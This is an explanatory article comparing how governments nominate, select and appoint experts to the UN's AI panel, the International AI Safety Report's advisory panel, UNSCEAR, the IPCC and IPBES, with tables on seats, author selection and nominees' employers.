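# How governments nominate and appoint experts to international AI assessment panels

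## What does it mean for a government to nominate or appoint a scientific expert?

An assessment panel is a group of experts that reviews existing research on a subject and reports what it shows, without making policy. Governments have relied on such panels since 1955, when the United Nations set one up for atomic radiation. Later panels cover climate change, biodiversity and, since 2025, artificial intelligence. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that these bodies keep their scientific standing partly by leaving regulation to others. For example, the radiation committee evaluates the sources and risks of radiation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency draws on its findings to shape safety standards.

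The newest of these bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states vote, created it in August 2025 to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. Its 40 members began serving in February 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* that July. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

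The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began outside the UN. Around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. Bengio chooses the writers. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts, and its members are nominees of some 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. (Bengio has also co-chaired the UN panel since March 2026, so the two bodies are less separate than their origins suggest.)

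People usually compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and has 195 participating governments. Those governments nominate scientists as authors and approve the summary of each report line by line.

### Four separate decisions

A phrase like "government-selected experts" combines at least four separate decisions. A state can control one and have no say in the next.

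To nominate an expert is to propose them as a candidate. Researchers could nominate themselves for the UN panel. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required an online form and a résumé of at most three pages, and did not list a government's signature as a requirement. States could also nominate people. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that established the panel, provided for "due consideration" of those nominations but did not specify how much weight they would carry.

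Researchers answering an open call may still have to pass a screening step in their own country. In Algeria, the University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told researchers to submit their files to their home institution by 20 October 2025 for a "national validation step", ten days before its deadline for the online application. One university's notice can't show how common such steps were, but it does show that nomination could be less open in practice than the UN's rules allowed.

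Selection means choosing among the nominated candidates, and most are eliminated at this stage. The UN panel received more than 2,600 applications, about 65 for each seat, and the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, drew up the list of 40. The IPCC also separates nomination from selection. Reporting on the 2010 call for authors, the IISD, a research institute that follows UN environmental negotiations, described governments' national offices proposing names and the Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership, selecting from them.

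Appointment is the formal act that gives the chosen person the seat. It can carry real power or almost none, depending on which names are submitted for approval. The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members, but it asked the Secretary-General for a list of 40 names for 40 seats, so it has no extra candidates to choose from. A complete list that the appointing body must accept or reject as a whole is called a slate. Slates give a state less control over individual appointments, because a government that objects to one person must either accept that person or vote against the other 39 as well.

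The power of removal or replacement determines who can end a membership early and who names the successor. Founding documents often don't address this. The Assembly's resolution fixes a three-year term but has no clause on removing a member or filling an empty seat. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the first set of rules for the Safety Report, provided for a review of the advisory panel's membership after each AI summit, which gave every government a regular chance to send someone else. Of the four powers, this one probably has the most effect on how a sitting member behaves, because the possibility of recall remains after she has been nominated and seated.

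A hypothetical case shows how a government's influence differs at nomination, selection and appointment. Dr Banda studies speech recognition at a public university, and her science ministry requires that it vet every application to the UN panel. The ministry can stop her nomination by refusing approval. If it approves her, the UN handles selection, and the ministry can write in her support but has no vote. She could still lose out to two stronger candidates from her own country, because the Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. At appointment, her government casts one of 193 votes, and afterwards it has no formal power to recall her.

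Suppose instead that Dr Banda applies on her own and tells nobody. Her government plays no part in the first decision and may not hear of her candidacy until the list comes out.

The Safety Report's advisory panel would treat Dr Banda differently. The British rules made participation depend on nomination by a nation, so her ministry nominates, selects and appoints her in a single act. It can also name someone else after the next summit. But the ministry has very little control over the report's text. Dr Banda comments on drafts, and Bengio, as chair, makes the final decision on the wording. If she still disagrees at the end, she can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording her view.

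States can also shape an assessment without choosing its experts, as they do through the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford, proposed an advisory council of states that could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority. The UN General Assembly did not give itself that power, but at its eighty-second session, in a review planned for 2027, it may decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

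### Representatives and experts in a personal capacity

A government representative speaks for a state, which can give her instructions and replace her if she does not follow them. An expert serving in a personal capacity takes no instructions from a government or an employer.

Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, with the legal status of "experts on mission", which the UN uses for people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that each member has promised neither to seek nor to accept instructions from any government or other source.

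That promise rules out taking orders, but it doesn't cover subtler influences from a government or company, such as a salary, a research grant or the hope of a later post. Nor does it cover sincere agreement. A scientist who has spent a career in state institutions may share the government's outlook and argue for it without instructions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists government and international organisations among the members' backgrounds, along with universities, companies and civil society. Employers raise the same difficulty as states. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four of the 40 members as holding their main jobs at big American technology firms.

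The UN required candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, these declarations and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the declarations. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. It did name the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues added that this is not evidence of capture. That seems right, since the missing information leaves outsiders unable to confirm or refute the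 members' independence.

"Representative" is just as loose a term. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists the report's advisers and describes them all as "nominated representatives". One is a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, and another is a professor of mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo. The two are probably not equally free to contradict their governments.

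Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has carried both labels. He appears on the British list as India's nominee and on the UN panel as a member in a personal capacity. The labels differ because the two bodies have different rules. To judge how independent members are, one would want to know who pays them, who can end their membership, what they have declared, and whether they have ever publicly disagreed with the government that put them forward.

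### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Whether governments ought to have a hand in any of this depends on what a panel is supposed to achieve, and "being trusted" is too vague a goal to argue about. A more useful vocabulary comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, who studied how scientific information reached decision makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. The best-known statement of the framework followed a year later, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). It separates three qualities:

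- Credibility is whether an audience finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for its own concerns and circumstances.
- Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on choices that the audience actually faces, and arrives in time to affect them.

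Each audience judges all three qualities for itself, so one government can find a report credible when another does not. Cash and colleagues also argue that information tends to go unused if it falls below a threshold on any one quality, however well it does on the other two. They give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the treaty parties it was meant for largely ignored because it did not address their questions. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question the assessment's legitimacy because it included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. These case studies come from environmental and agricultural policy, and nobody has measured such thresholds for AI. The framework is more useful for sorting arguments than for predicting what a given panel will achieve.

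Membership attracts so much dispute because it affects both a panel's credibility and its legitimacy, sometimes in opposite directions. Most officials cannot check the science themselves, so they judge credibility partly by who took part. They judge legitimacy by who took part as well, and by how those people were chosen. Adding nominees from governments that feel left out may make a panel seem fairer to those governments but lead other readers to conclude that politics has influenced the science. Cash and colleagues describe this tension, but they also find that a step which strengthens one quality sometimes strengthens another. Oweke sees the same dilemma in the UN panel, where too much government involvement can undermine its scientific credibility and complete isolation from governments can leave its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

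### Three claims about state selection

Arguments over who should choose the experts mostly rest on three factual claims.

One claim is that experts chosen by states will be loyal to those states. The United States raised a version of this worry about the UN panel. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted the American speaker as refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and as complaining that the choice of members was "nontransparent". If the claim is true, it damages the panel's credibility. Proving it would require evidence that connects what members do to who nominated them or who can remove them. Finding that experts from one country tend to agree with their government is not enough, since shared training or circumstances could produce the same pattern.

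The second claim is that geographic balance, a spread of members across world regions and levels of development, reduces a panel's expertise. This seems somewhat plausible for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet each country can fill at most two of the panel's 40 seats. How much expertise is lost depends on how many strong candidates the limit excludes and on what the panel needs to know. Its remit includes the effects of AI on societies everywhere, and people who build frontier models are not obviously the best judges of those effects.

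The third claim, that governments will accept the findings of experts they helped to choose, is the main argument for state involvement. It is a claim about legitimacy, and the IPCC is the usual model for it. Velasco and colleagues (the lead author works for the UN office that coordinates the UN panel's secretariat) credit the IPCC's line-by-line approval of summaries with securing "political buy-in" from all its participating governments. But IPCC governments also nominate authors, so we can't tell from their acceptance of a report whether nomination or approval produced it. The UN panel separates the two better. States had a part in choosing its members, but according to the United Nations, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. If governments accept its reports, it won't be because they approved the wording first.

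## How do the older climate, biodiversity and radiation panels use government nominations?

Governments influence who serves on all three older panels, but at different points. On the UN's radiation committee, each seat belongs to a state, which chooses the scientists who fill it. The IPCC's governments nominate far more authors than the reports need and elect the officers who choose among the nominees. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, uses much of the IPCC's method but reserves most author places for government nominees.

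### The radiation committee gives its seats to states

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has 31 member states, which the General Assembly chooses. Each member government names its own scientists, and no outside body chooses among candidates. A ministry can therefore nominate, select and appoint in one step, as it can for the Safety Report's advisory panel. UNSCEAR's scientists have more power than that panel's members, though, because UNSCEAR approves its own reports.

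This arrangement dates from 1955, when hydrogen bomb tests had made radioactive fallout a public worry. Eight countries proposed a committee of eleven states, each of which would send "one scientist". In a debate that November, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), the Indian delegate, Menon, asked that the wording allow each state more than one. He argued that one scientist could not do the work alone and would have to nominate his own colleagues, so governments would in effect be delegating their power to designate representatives. Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom feared that this change would make the committee unwieldy, and preferred a Canadian suggestion that each scientist could call on alternates and consultants.

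The Assembly adopted the Canadian formula in a resolution in December without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). The resolution asked each member government to designate one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants as appropriate.

Delegates argued harder over which countries should get a seat. Menon wanted to avoid an "oligarchy in the field of atomic energy", and suggested that countries uncommitted in that field might be best placed to examine the facts scientifically. Dixon answered that geography should not be the dominant consideration "in so exceptional a case" and that the committee needed the scientists with the most experience. Ecuador's delegate, Trujillo, speaking for twenty Latin American countries, pointed out that the draft gave four seats to "Anglo-Saxon countries" and one to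 Latin America, and proposed adding Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt. He argued that this would not reduce the committee's expertise, since those countries had scientists fully up to the standard of the original eleven.

The four countries got their seats, bringing the total to fifteen. The Assembly was voting on countries and governments had yet to name anyone, so nobody had to test Trujillo's claim about the scientists. Under this model, the public argument is generally about which states get seats. A ministry later chooses the individual internally, and outsiders have little chance to compare the person sent with the people passed over.

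By 2010 UNSCEAR had 21 members, and six more countries attended as observers: Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Ukraine. The Assembly asked for objective membership criteria that would apply equally to old and new members. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2010) proposed judging any new member on what it could contribute, and warned against a large increase. UNSCEAR works mostly by consensus among scientists, which is harder to reach in a bigger group. It would also have to limit the size of delegations, so adding countries could reduce the range of expertise at its meetings. Its secretariat was already short of staff and had taken ten years to gain one post.

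These worries are reasonable, but the people who raised them already had seats. The 20 members present reached the conclusions, and UNSCEAR noted that the six observers did not necessarily agree. The remaining member had contributed nothing in the previous ten years but kept its seat. When a seat belongs to a state, an inactive government can leave it empty while scientists from other countries have no seat.

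UNSCEAR had some ways around this. Scientists from the Netherlands, which was not a member, served in Belgium's delegation, and Czech scientists served in Slovakia's. The committee could also bring in outside experts to help draft documents or observe particular discussions, as it did when it updated its work on the Chernobyl accident.

The Assembly admitted all six observers in 2011 and four more countries in 2021. The larger committee's session in May 2024 drew about 180 scientists from 30 member states and ten international organisations, and approved two reports, according to the UN Information Service (2024). That is about six scientists per member state, so Menon largely got the plural he wanted instead of "one scientist". The session is some evidence against the warnings of 2010, though a committee can keep approving reports while becoming slower or less thorough. There is more support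 for the worry about staffing. In the UN General Assembly's resolution *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (December 2025), member states warned that a continued freeze on appointments to the secretariat would delay the committee's programme.

The same resolution praised UNSCEAR for its scientific competence and independence of judgement. This praise is weak evidence that the delegates act independently, because it comes from the states that choose them. But it shows that governments see no contradiction between naming the scientists and calling the committee independent. The UN panel's founders took a different view and had its members serve in a personal capacity.

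### How the IPCC turns nominations into author teams

An IPCC assessment has three main volumes, each written by a separate working group. They cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and how to limit climate change. Each volume of the current assessment has about 220 volunteers in three senior roles. Lead authors write sections of a chapter, coordinating lead authors are responsible for the whole chapter, and review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with comments on their drafts.

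The rules for choosing IPCC authors are in Appendix A to the panel's governing principles, as amended by the IPCC (2013). Governments influence a report before its authors are named, because they agree its scope and outline. Experts draft the outline at a scoping meeting. The officers of the relevant working group choose these experts from nominations by governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau.

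The co-chairs of a working group then call for authors, asking governments and observer organisations to identify suitable experts for each area of the report. In each country the request goes to the focal point, the national office through which a government deals with the IPCC. The focal point keeps a list of national experts. It also collects the government's comments on later drafts and sends them in as a single set, so the office that nominates a scientist may later submit criticism of her chapter.

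Appendix A does not prescribe how a focal point finds its candidates. In Britain, researchers apply to the focal point when a call opens, and it nominates those who meet its selection criteria, according to the official guidance *Contributing to the IPCC*. Another government could ask a few institutes for names, or nominate its own officials, without breaking any IPCC rule.

Experts can also be nominated by an observer organisation instead of their national focal point. Observer organisations are bodies with relevant expertise that the IPCC has admitted to its sessions, including universities, research networks and campaign groups. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, advised would-be authors to go through the focal point and turn to an observer organisation if necessary. For the current assessment, Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers,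 listed several authors whom the IPCC had selected from its nominations. One of them, lead author Emmanuel Nzunda, thanked the network for "championing diverse voices".

The Bureau then selects the experts, in practice through the members who run each working group, its two co-chairs and seven or eight vice-chairs. For the current assessment, the IPCC told those who had taken part in the nominations that these officers had considered every name and drawn up the final list. Appendix A also lets them pick experts who were not nominated but are "known through their publications and works", so a government cannot be sure of keeping a leading scientist out by leaving her off its list.

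When they put together a team, the officers have to aim for four things:

- a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
- geographical representation, with at least one author and normally two or more from developing countries;
- a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience;
- gender balance.

Appendix A sets a number only for the geographical aim, and that number is low. It gives no weights for trading one aim against another, and it has no equivalent of the UN panel's nationality limit. For chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to include experts from that region, but it should also use outsiders who can make an essential contribution. The officers therefore have a lot of discretion. They must report to governments on the selection process and on how far they achieved the aims, but governments don't vote on the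 authors, either individually or as a slate.

Some contributors need no nomination. Lead authors can enlist contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data for a section. The IPCC's chair proposes, and the Bureau agrees to, the members of the team that writes the synthesis report, a shorter document that draws the three volumes together.

Suppose that Dr Banda, the researcher whose ministry vets her applications, worked on rainfall instead of speech recognition. If her ministry refused to nominate her, an observer organisation could still do so, the Bureau could choose her on the strength of her papers, or a lead author could ask her to contribute. Contributing would give her much less influence, since the lead authors decide what to do with her material. The ministry's refusal would therefore make it harder for her to take part in the report, but wouldn't prevent it. On UNSCEAR, a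 refusal would exclude her unless another country took her into its delegation.

### Governments elect the people who select the authors

Governments have more control over the IPCC's Bureau than over its report authors. Only governments can nominate candidates for the Bureau (IPCC, 2022). A government should not nominate another country's national unless that person's own government consents, a condition that does not apply to authors. Each delegation has one vote, and the ballot is secret unless governments decide otherwise. A candidate needs a simple majority to win, and if nobody gets one, the leading two go to a run-off.

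The IPCC Bureau has 34 members. The chair does not count towards any region, and six regions share the other 33 seats. The IPCC uses the regions of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its two parent bodies, so Europe includes Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria.

| Region | Countries | Bureau seats | Countries per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
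| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |

South America thus has about two and a half times as many seats per country as Africa. A comparison by population would give quite different results, since Asia has six seats and well over half of the world's people.

Voting follows a fixed order, starting with the chair, then the vice-chairs, the working group co-chairs and the working group vice-chairs. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates come off later ballots. A well-qualified candidate can therefore miss out before the vote on her post because people from her own country or a neighbouring one won earlier rounds.

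One co-chair of each working group must come from a developing country. At least one must come from a country that is ready to host the group's technical support unit, the staff office that organises its work. The hosting requirement favours governments that can pay for an office over several years. It also makes the working group depend on the host government's continued goodwill, which became a practical problem in 2025.

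States can change the leadership at periodic elections, as they did when they replaced the sitting chair in 2002. They have less power between elections, because the rules contain no procedure for a government to recall a Bureau member it nominated. If a member other than the chair resigns or cannot continue, her region nominates a replacement, so her government does not automatically name the successor.

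Together, these rules give governments an indirect influence on authorship that is hard to measure. A bloc of states could elect sympathetic officers, who would then choose sympathetic authors. But the bloc would need a majority in a secret ballot, its officers would share each working group with people from every other region, and they would have to report on their choices to all the governments. It seems much easier for a single state to influence the report by leaving critics off its own list of nominees.

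### What the 2010 review changed

Several of the IPCC's rules on author selection originated in an outside review. In early 2010 the IPCC admitted that its previous assessment had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, which national science academies had set up to advise international organisations, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council published its report that August.

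The council found that the selection of authors lacked clear criteria, and some of the people it consulted complained that politics sometimes counted for more than scientific merit. It recommended a formal process and criteria for choosing coordinating lead authors and lead authors, but did not propose taking nominations away from governments. It also wanted more openness about who attended scoping meetings, more use of local experts in the regional chapters, and a strict conflict-of-interest policy.

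The IPCC adopted much of this advice over the next few years. Its earlier rules already called for a range of views, geographical representation and authors from developing countries. The amended Appendix A added gender balance, a mixture of new and experienced authors, and a duty for officers to report how they made their choices. The IPCC adopted the advice on regional chapters almost unchanged. In November 2011 the IPCC (2011) also decided how to select participants for its workshops and expert meetings. A conflict-of-interest policy now covers both Bureau candidates and authors.

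These changes mostly affect what happens after governments submit their nominations. If a focal point overlooks good scientists or favours loyal ones, better selection criteria can help the Bureau reject a weak nominee, but not identify the people who were left out. The IPCC could have required focal points to hold open calls or publish the criteria they apply, but Appendix A requires neither. The main protections against a poor national process are nominations from observer organisations and the Bureau's freedom to choose experts who aren't on the lists, and both existed before the review.

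### Who got through in the sixth and seventh assessments

The IPCC chose authors for its sixth assessment in 2018 and for its seventh in 2025. It received about 2,860 names for the sixth. The other figures come from the IPCC's (2025) announcement of the seventh assessment's authors, except the selection rates, which are calculated from the totals.

| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|
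| Nominees | about 2,860 | 3,771 |
| Authors and review editors chosen | 721 | 664 |
| Selection rate | about 25% | 17.6% |
| Countries | more than 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

("Economies in transition" are mostly formerly communist countries in Europe and Central Asia.)

An IPCC nominee's chance of selection fell from about one in four to a little better than one in six, because the number of candidates rose by almost a third while the number of places shrank. That is still far higher than the UN panel's rate of about 1.5 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because anyone could apply to the UN panel, whereas focal points had already screened many of the IPCC's nominees. The 3,771 nominees exclude researchers whom a focal point rejected, unless someone else nominated them, so the IPCC's selection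 rate among everyone who wanted to take part is lower by an unknown amount.

The developing-country share of IPCC authors rose mainly because the IPCC appointed fewer authors from other countries. Applying the percentages to the totals gives roughly 317 developing-country authors in the sixth assessment and 339 in the seventh, an increase of about 22. Over the same period, the number from other countries fell from about 404 to 325. The number of women rose more, from about 238 to 305, while the number of men fell by more than 120.

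The totals cannot show whether governments or the Bureau caused these shifts. Focal points may have nominated more women and more scientists from developing countries, or the officers may have favoured such candidates from a similar pool. To separate the two, one would need the make-up of the nominees as well as that of the authors. (Researchers who have studied who gets chosen had to deal with the same problem, and their findings bear on whether geographic balance costs expertise.)

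The share of authors "from a developing country" also depends on whether the count uses nationality or place of work. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts by place of work and reports that 42 per cent of authors are at institutions in the global south. That is a record, but it is nine points below the IPCC's own figure. Part of the gap probably comes from the IPCC's inclusion of economies in transition, and part may come from scientists who hold the passport of a developing country but work in a rich one. A rule that counts only nationality assumes that a Kenyan hydrologist employed in Leeds adds Kenyan experience to a chapter, which is debatable. The UN panel's cap has the same limitation.

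### IPBES reserves most places for government nominees

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 to do for nature what the IPCC does for climate. Its authors are volunteers too, and governments approve its summaries line by line.

A committee called the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors. It has 25 members, five from each of the UN's regional groups: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and a group that combines Western Europe with countries such as Canada and Australia. Member governments nominate candidates, each region agrees on its names, and the governments elect the committee in their plenary session. Members serve for their personal expertise and are not supposed to represent their regions. A separate Bureau of ten, two from each region, handles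 administration.

Giving each region the same number of seats is simpler than the IPCC's formula but not obviously fairer. Eastern Europe, with 23 UN member states, gets the same five seats as Africa, with 54. However, no region can dominate the selection of authors, and each region has enough committee members to cover more than one discipline.

Both governments and other organisations can nominate authors, as they can at the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC, this panel has a quota: no more than 20 per cent of the authors and review editors whom the committee selects may be nominees of organisations other than governments. In a team of 150, governments must therefore have nominated at least 120 people. The quota depends on who nominated the person, not on who employs them, so a university professor whom her environment ministry nominated counts as a government nominee.

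There is a case for reserving most places for government nominees, as IPBES does. Governments pay for IPBES and are its main audience, and they may take more interest in reports whose authors they proposed. The quota also limits the influence of large conservation organisations and well-funded research networks, most of which have their headquarters in rich countries. But a scientist whose government will not nominate her has to compete for at most a fifth of the places. The IPCC sets no such limit, and under Appendix A its Bureau could choose half of a chapter's authors from observers' nominees.

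The quota makes IPBES especially dependent on government nominations, which have often been lopsided. Early calls brought in many ecologists but comparatively few social scientists or experts in indigenous and local knowledge, and some regions, including Eastern Europe, nominated too few people. Careful selection can't correct these imbalances in the pool. In 2016 the IPBES plenary agreed a procedure for filling the gaps, which lets the platform ask for more names to meet a particular need, such as an economist from an under-represented region.

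The UN panel's open call made the Secretary-General much less likely to run out of candidates from a given region or discipline. Such a call mostly removes the need for gap-filling, but it does not ensure, as IPBES's quota does, that most of the experts have some government's support.

### When the United States stopped nominating authors

The United States, one of the IPCC's largest contributors, withdrew in 2025. It sent no delegation to the February session in Hangzhou, China, where governments agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment, and it nominated no authors when the call went out that spring.

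American universities used the observer route instead. Several that already had observer status at the IPCC formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, ran the alliance's call for applications. The alliance screened applicants and sent names to the IPCC, much as a focal point would have done. Americans were among the 664 authors and review editors announced in August.

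The IPCC did not have to change any rule to allow this. Under Appendix A, lists from governments and observer organisations are equally valid sources of names, and an observer can nominate a candidate without her government's permission. The episode is therefore good evidence that a state's refusal to nominate need not exclude its scientists. It may be weaker evidence for smaller or poorer countries. The United States has many research universities with observer status, and a scientific society with the staff to run a national call within weeks. A scientist in a country with neither would depend on an international network such as Future Earth, or on the Bureau knowing her work.

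The government's withdrawal did more damage to the IPCC's leadership. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, had been elected co-chair of the working group on limiting climate change in 2023. Before the Hangzhou session, NASA stopped her from travelling and ended the contract for the American staff of her group's technical support unit. Calvin remained co-chair because the rules gave Washington no power to recall her. But the government employed her and paid for her office, so it could make the job much harder without removing her. A ban on taking instructions, like the one that binds members of the UN panel, would not have prevented that either.

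In January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, and directed federal agencies to stop taking part in them or funding them. The order did not forbid university scientists from continuing to write their chapters, which are due to start appearing in mid-2028. Scientists who work for federal agencies are in a more difficult position.

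The legal effect of leaving the IPCC is less clear. The IPCC's election rules define its members as states that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so a country that stays in the UN still meets the definition. A later administration could probably send a delegation again without applying to rejoin.

The consequences are harsher at IPBES. Without a government to nominate them, American biodiversity researchers must compete with every other candidate who lacks government support for the fifth of places open to other organisations' nominees. The academic route does not extend to leadership posts in either body. Universities cannot nominate anyone for the IPCC's Bureau. An American could succeed Calvin in the next Bureau only if a government nominated them, and under the rules, other governments are asked not to nominate an American without the US government's consent.

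## Who are the government nominees advising the International AI Safety Report?

The IPCC helped inspire the Safety Report's guiding principles, according to the UK government's February 2024 press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. But governments nominate potential authors for the IPCC, whereas they nominate only advisers for the Safety Report.

In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, suggested a bigger role for governments. He said the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, would "all have a hand in" writing the report. Under the rules Britain published that day, however, only people Bengio appointed would write it.

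### One seat for each country on the guest list

The Expert Advisory Panel has a seat for each of the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit, including Britain as host. The EU and the UN have also had seats from the start. The OECD gained one between the interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025, bringing the total to 33.

By using the guest list, Britain avoided the kind of argument over seats that delegates had when they set up UNSCEAR, but it also left out most countries. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three Latin American ones (Brazil, Chile and Mexico) have seats, and the rules have no procedure for others to apply.

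The rules also don't set qualifications for nominees or tell governments how to find them. A ministry can run an open competition or send one of its own staff. Some governments took a while to name anyone. The press release announced 32 members, but two seats were still empty. *An International AI Panel* (Arnold, 2024), a blog post, reproduces the original list, which has Kenya and the Philippines "awaiting nomination".

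### What nominees can and cannot do

The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, to give feedback on drafts. Bengio (2024) acknowledged in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the panel also helped shape the scope of the interim report. But nominees cannot set the scope themselves, choose or reject writers, or block publication. Bengio and the secretariat, the staff who run the process, try to bring the panel to a consensus, and Bengio makes the decision if the panel cannot agree.

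Nominees are one of several groups that review the report. For the February 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel then commented on a full draft, as did senior researchers and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and the writers used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. A government's nominee therefore has little more formal power over the text than a company's reviewer does.

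Nominees also have the right to put a disagreement on record. The interim report contains two disagreements, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and deputy head of its science funding agency. He found the report's tone too negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the spread of information. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

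The tables of contents of the full 2025 and 2026 reports show no section for differing views. Perhaps the drafting process dealt with the nominees' objections, or perhaps few nominees thought it worth writing a formal note, which does not oblige Bengio to change anything. Seoighe had asked for broader coverage, but the 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

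Nominees are also supposed to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. When Spain nominated the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, her institute said that sharing the findings would help policymakers and technologists make informed decisions (de Miguel (2024), in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*). An official with access to ministers may promote the findings better than a distinguished researcher, which gives governments a legitimate reason to nominate officials.

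The rules don't require nominees to refuse instructions from their governments, although members of the UN panel must. A nominee from a ministry could clear her comments with colleagues before sending them, or submit comments that her colleagues wrote, without breaking any published rule.

### Bengio chooses the writers

Under the UK government's rules, Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on their work. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises on who should be in the writing group. The rules call for a range of backgrounds and expertise. They do not require an open call, and governments have no formal part in the choice.

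The 2026 edition has 24 senior advisers and 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. Some of the writers are early in their careers. For example, the University of Cambridge reported that Tiancheng Hu, a PhD student there, co-wrote the section on what current AI systems can do. The senior advisers are better known, and include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

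Most of the writers work at universities, research institutes and think tanks. None lists a ministry or a leading AI developer as an employer, though one works for a research funding agency of the British government. Nine are at American universities, and none of the writers lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or India. The senior advisers are a little more spread out geographically and include people at universities in Brazil, Chile and China.

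Britain has a closer connection to the report than any other state. Its government hosts the secretariat, which collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five at Mila, a Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The UK government states on its *International AI Safety Report 2025* page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Bengio has also written that Britain's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him.

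### Who employs the nominees?

The UK government's July 2025 notice lists a job title for every sitting member. The count below groups members by the employer or office given there, regardless of training, so a chief scientist in a ministry counts as an official, and a professor at a state university or a national academy of sciences counts as an academic. "Other" covers research centres, associations and advisory bodies that fit none of the other groups.

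| Employer | Seats | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| National ministry or agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| EU, OECD or UN | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| University or academy of sciences | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
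| Other | 6 | Germany, Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain, Ukraine |
| Vacant | 2 | Australia, Philippines |

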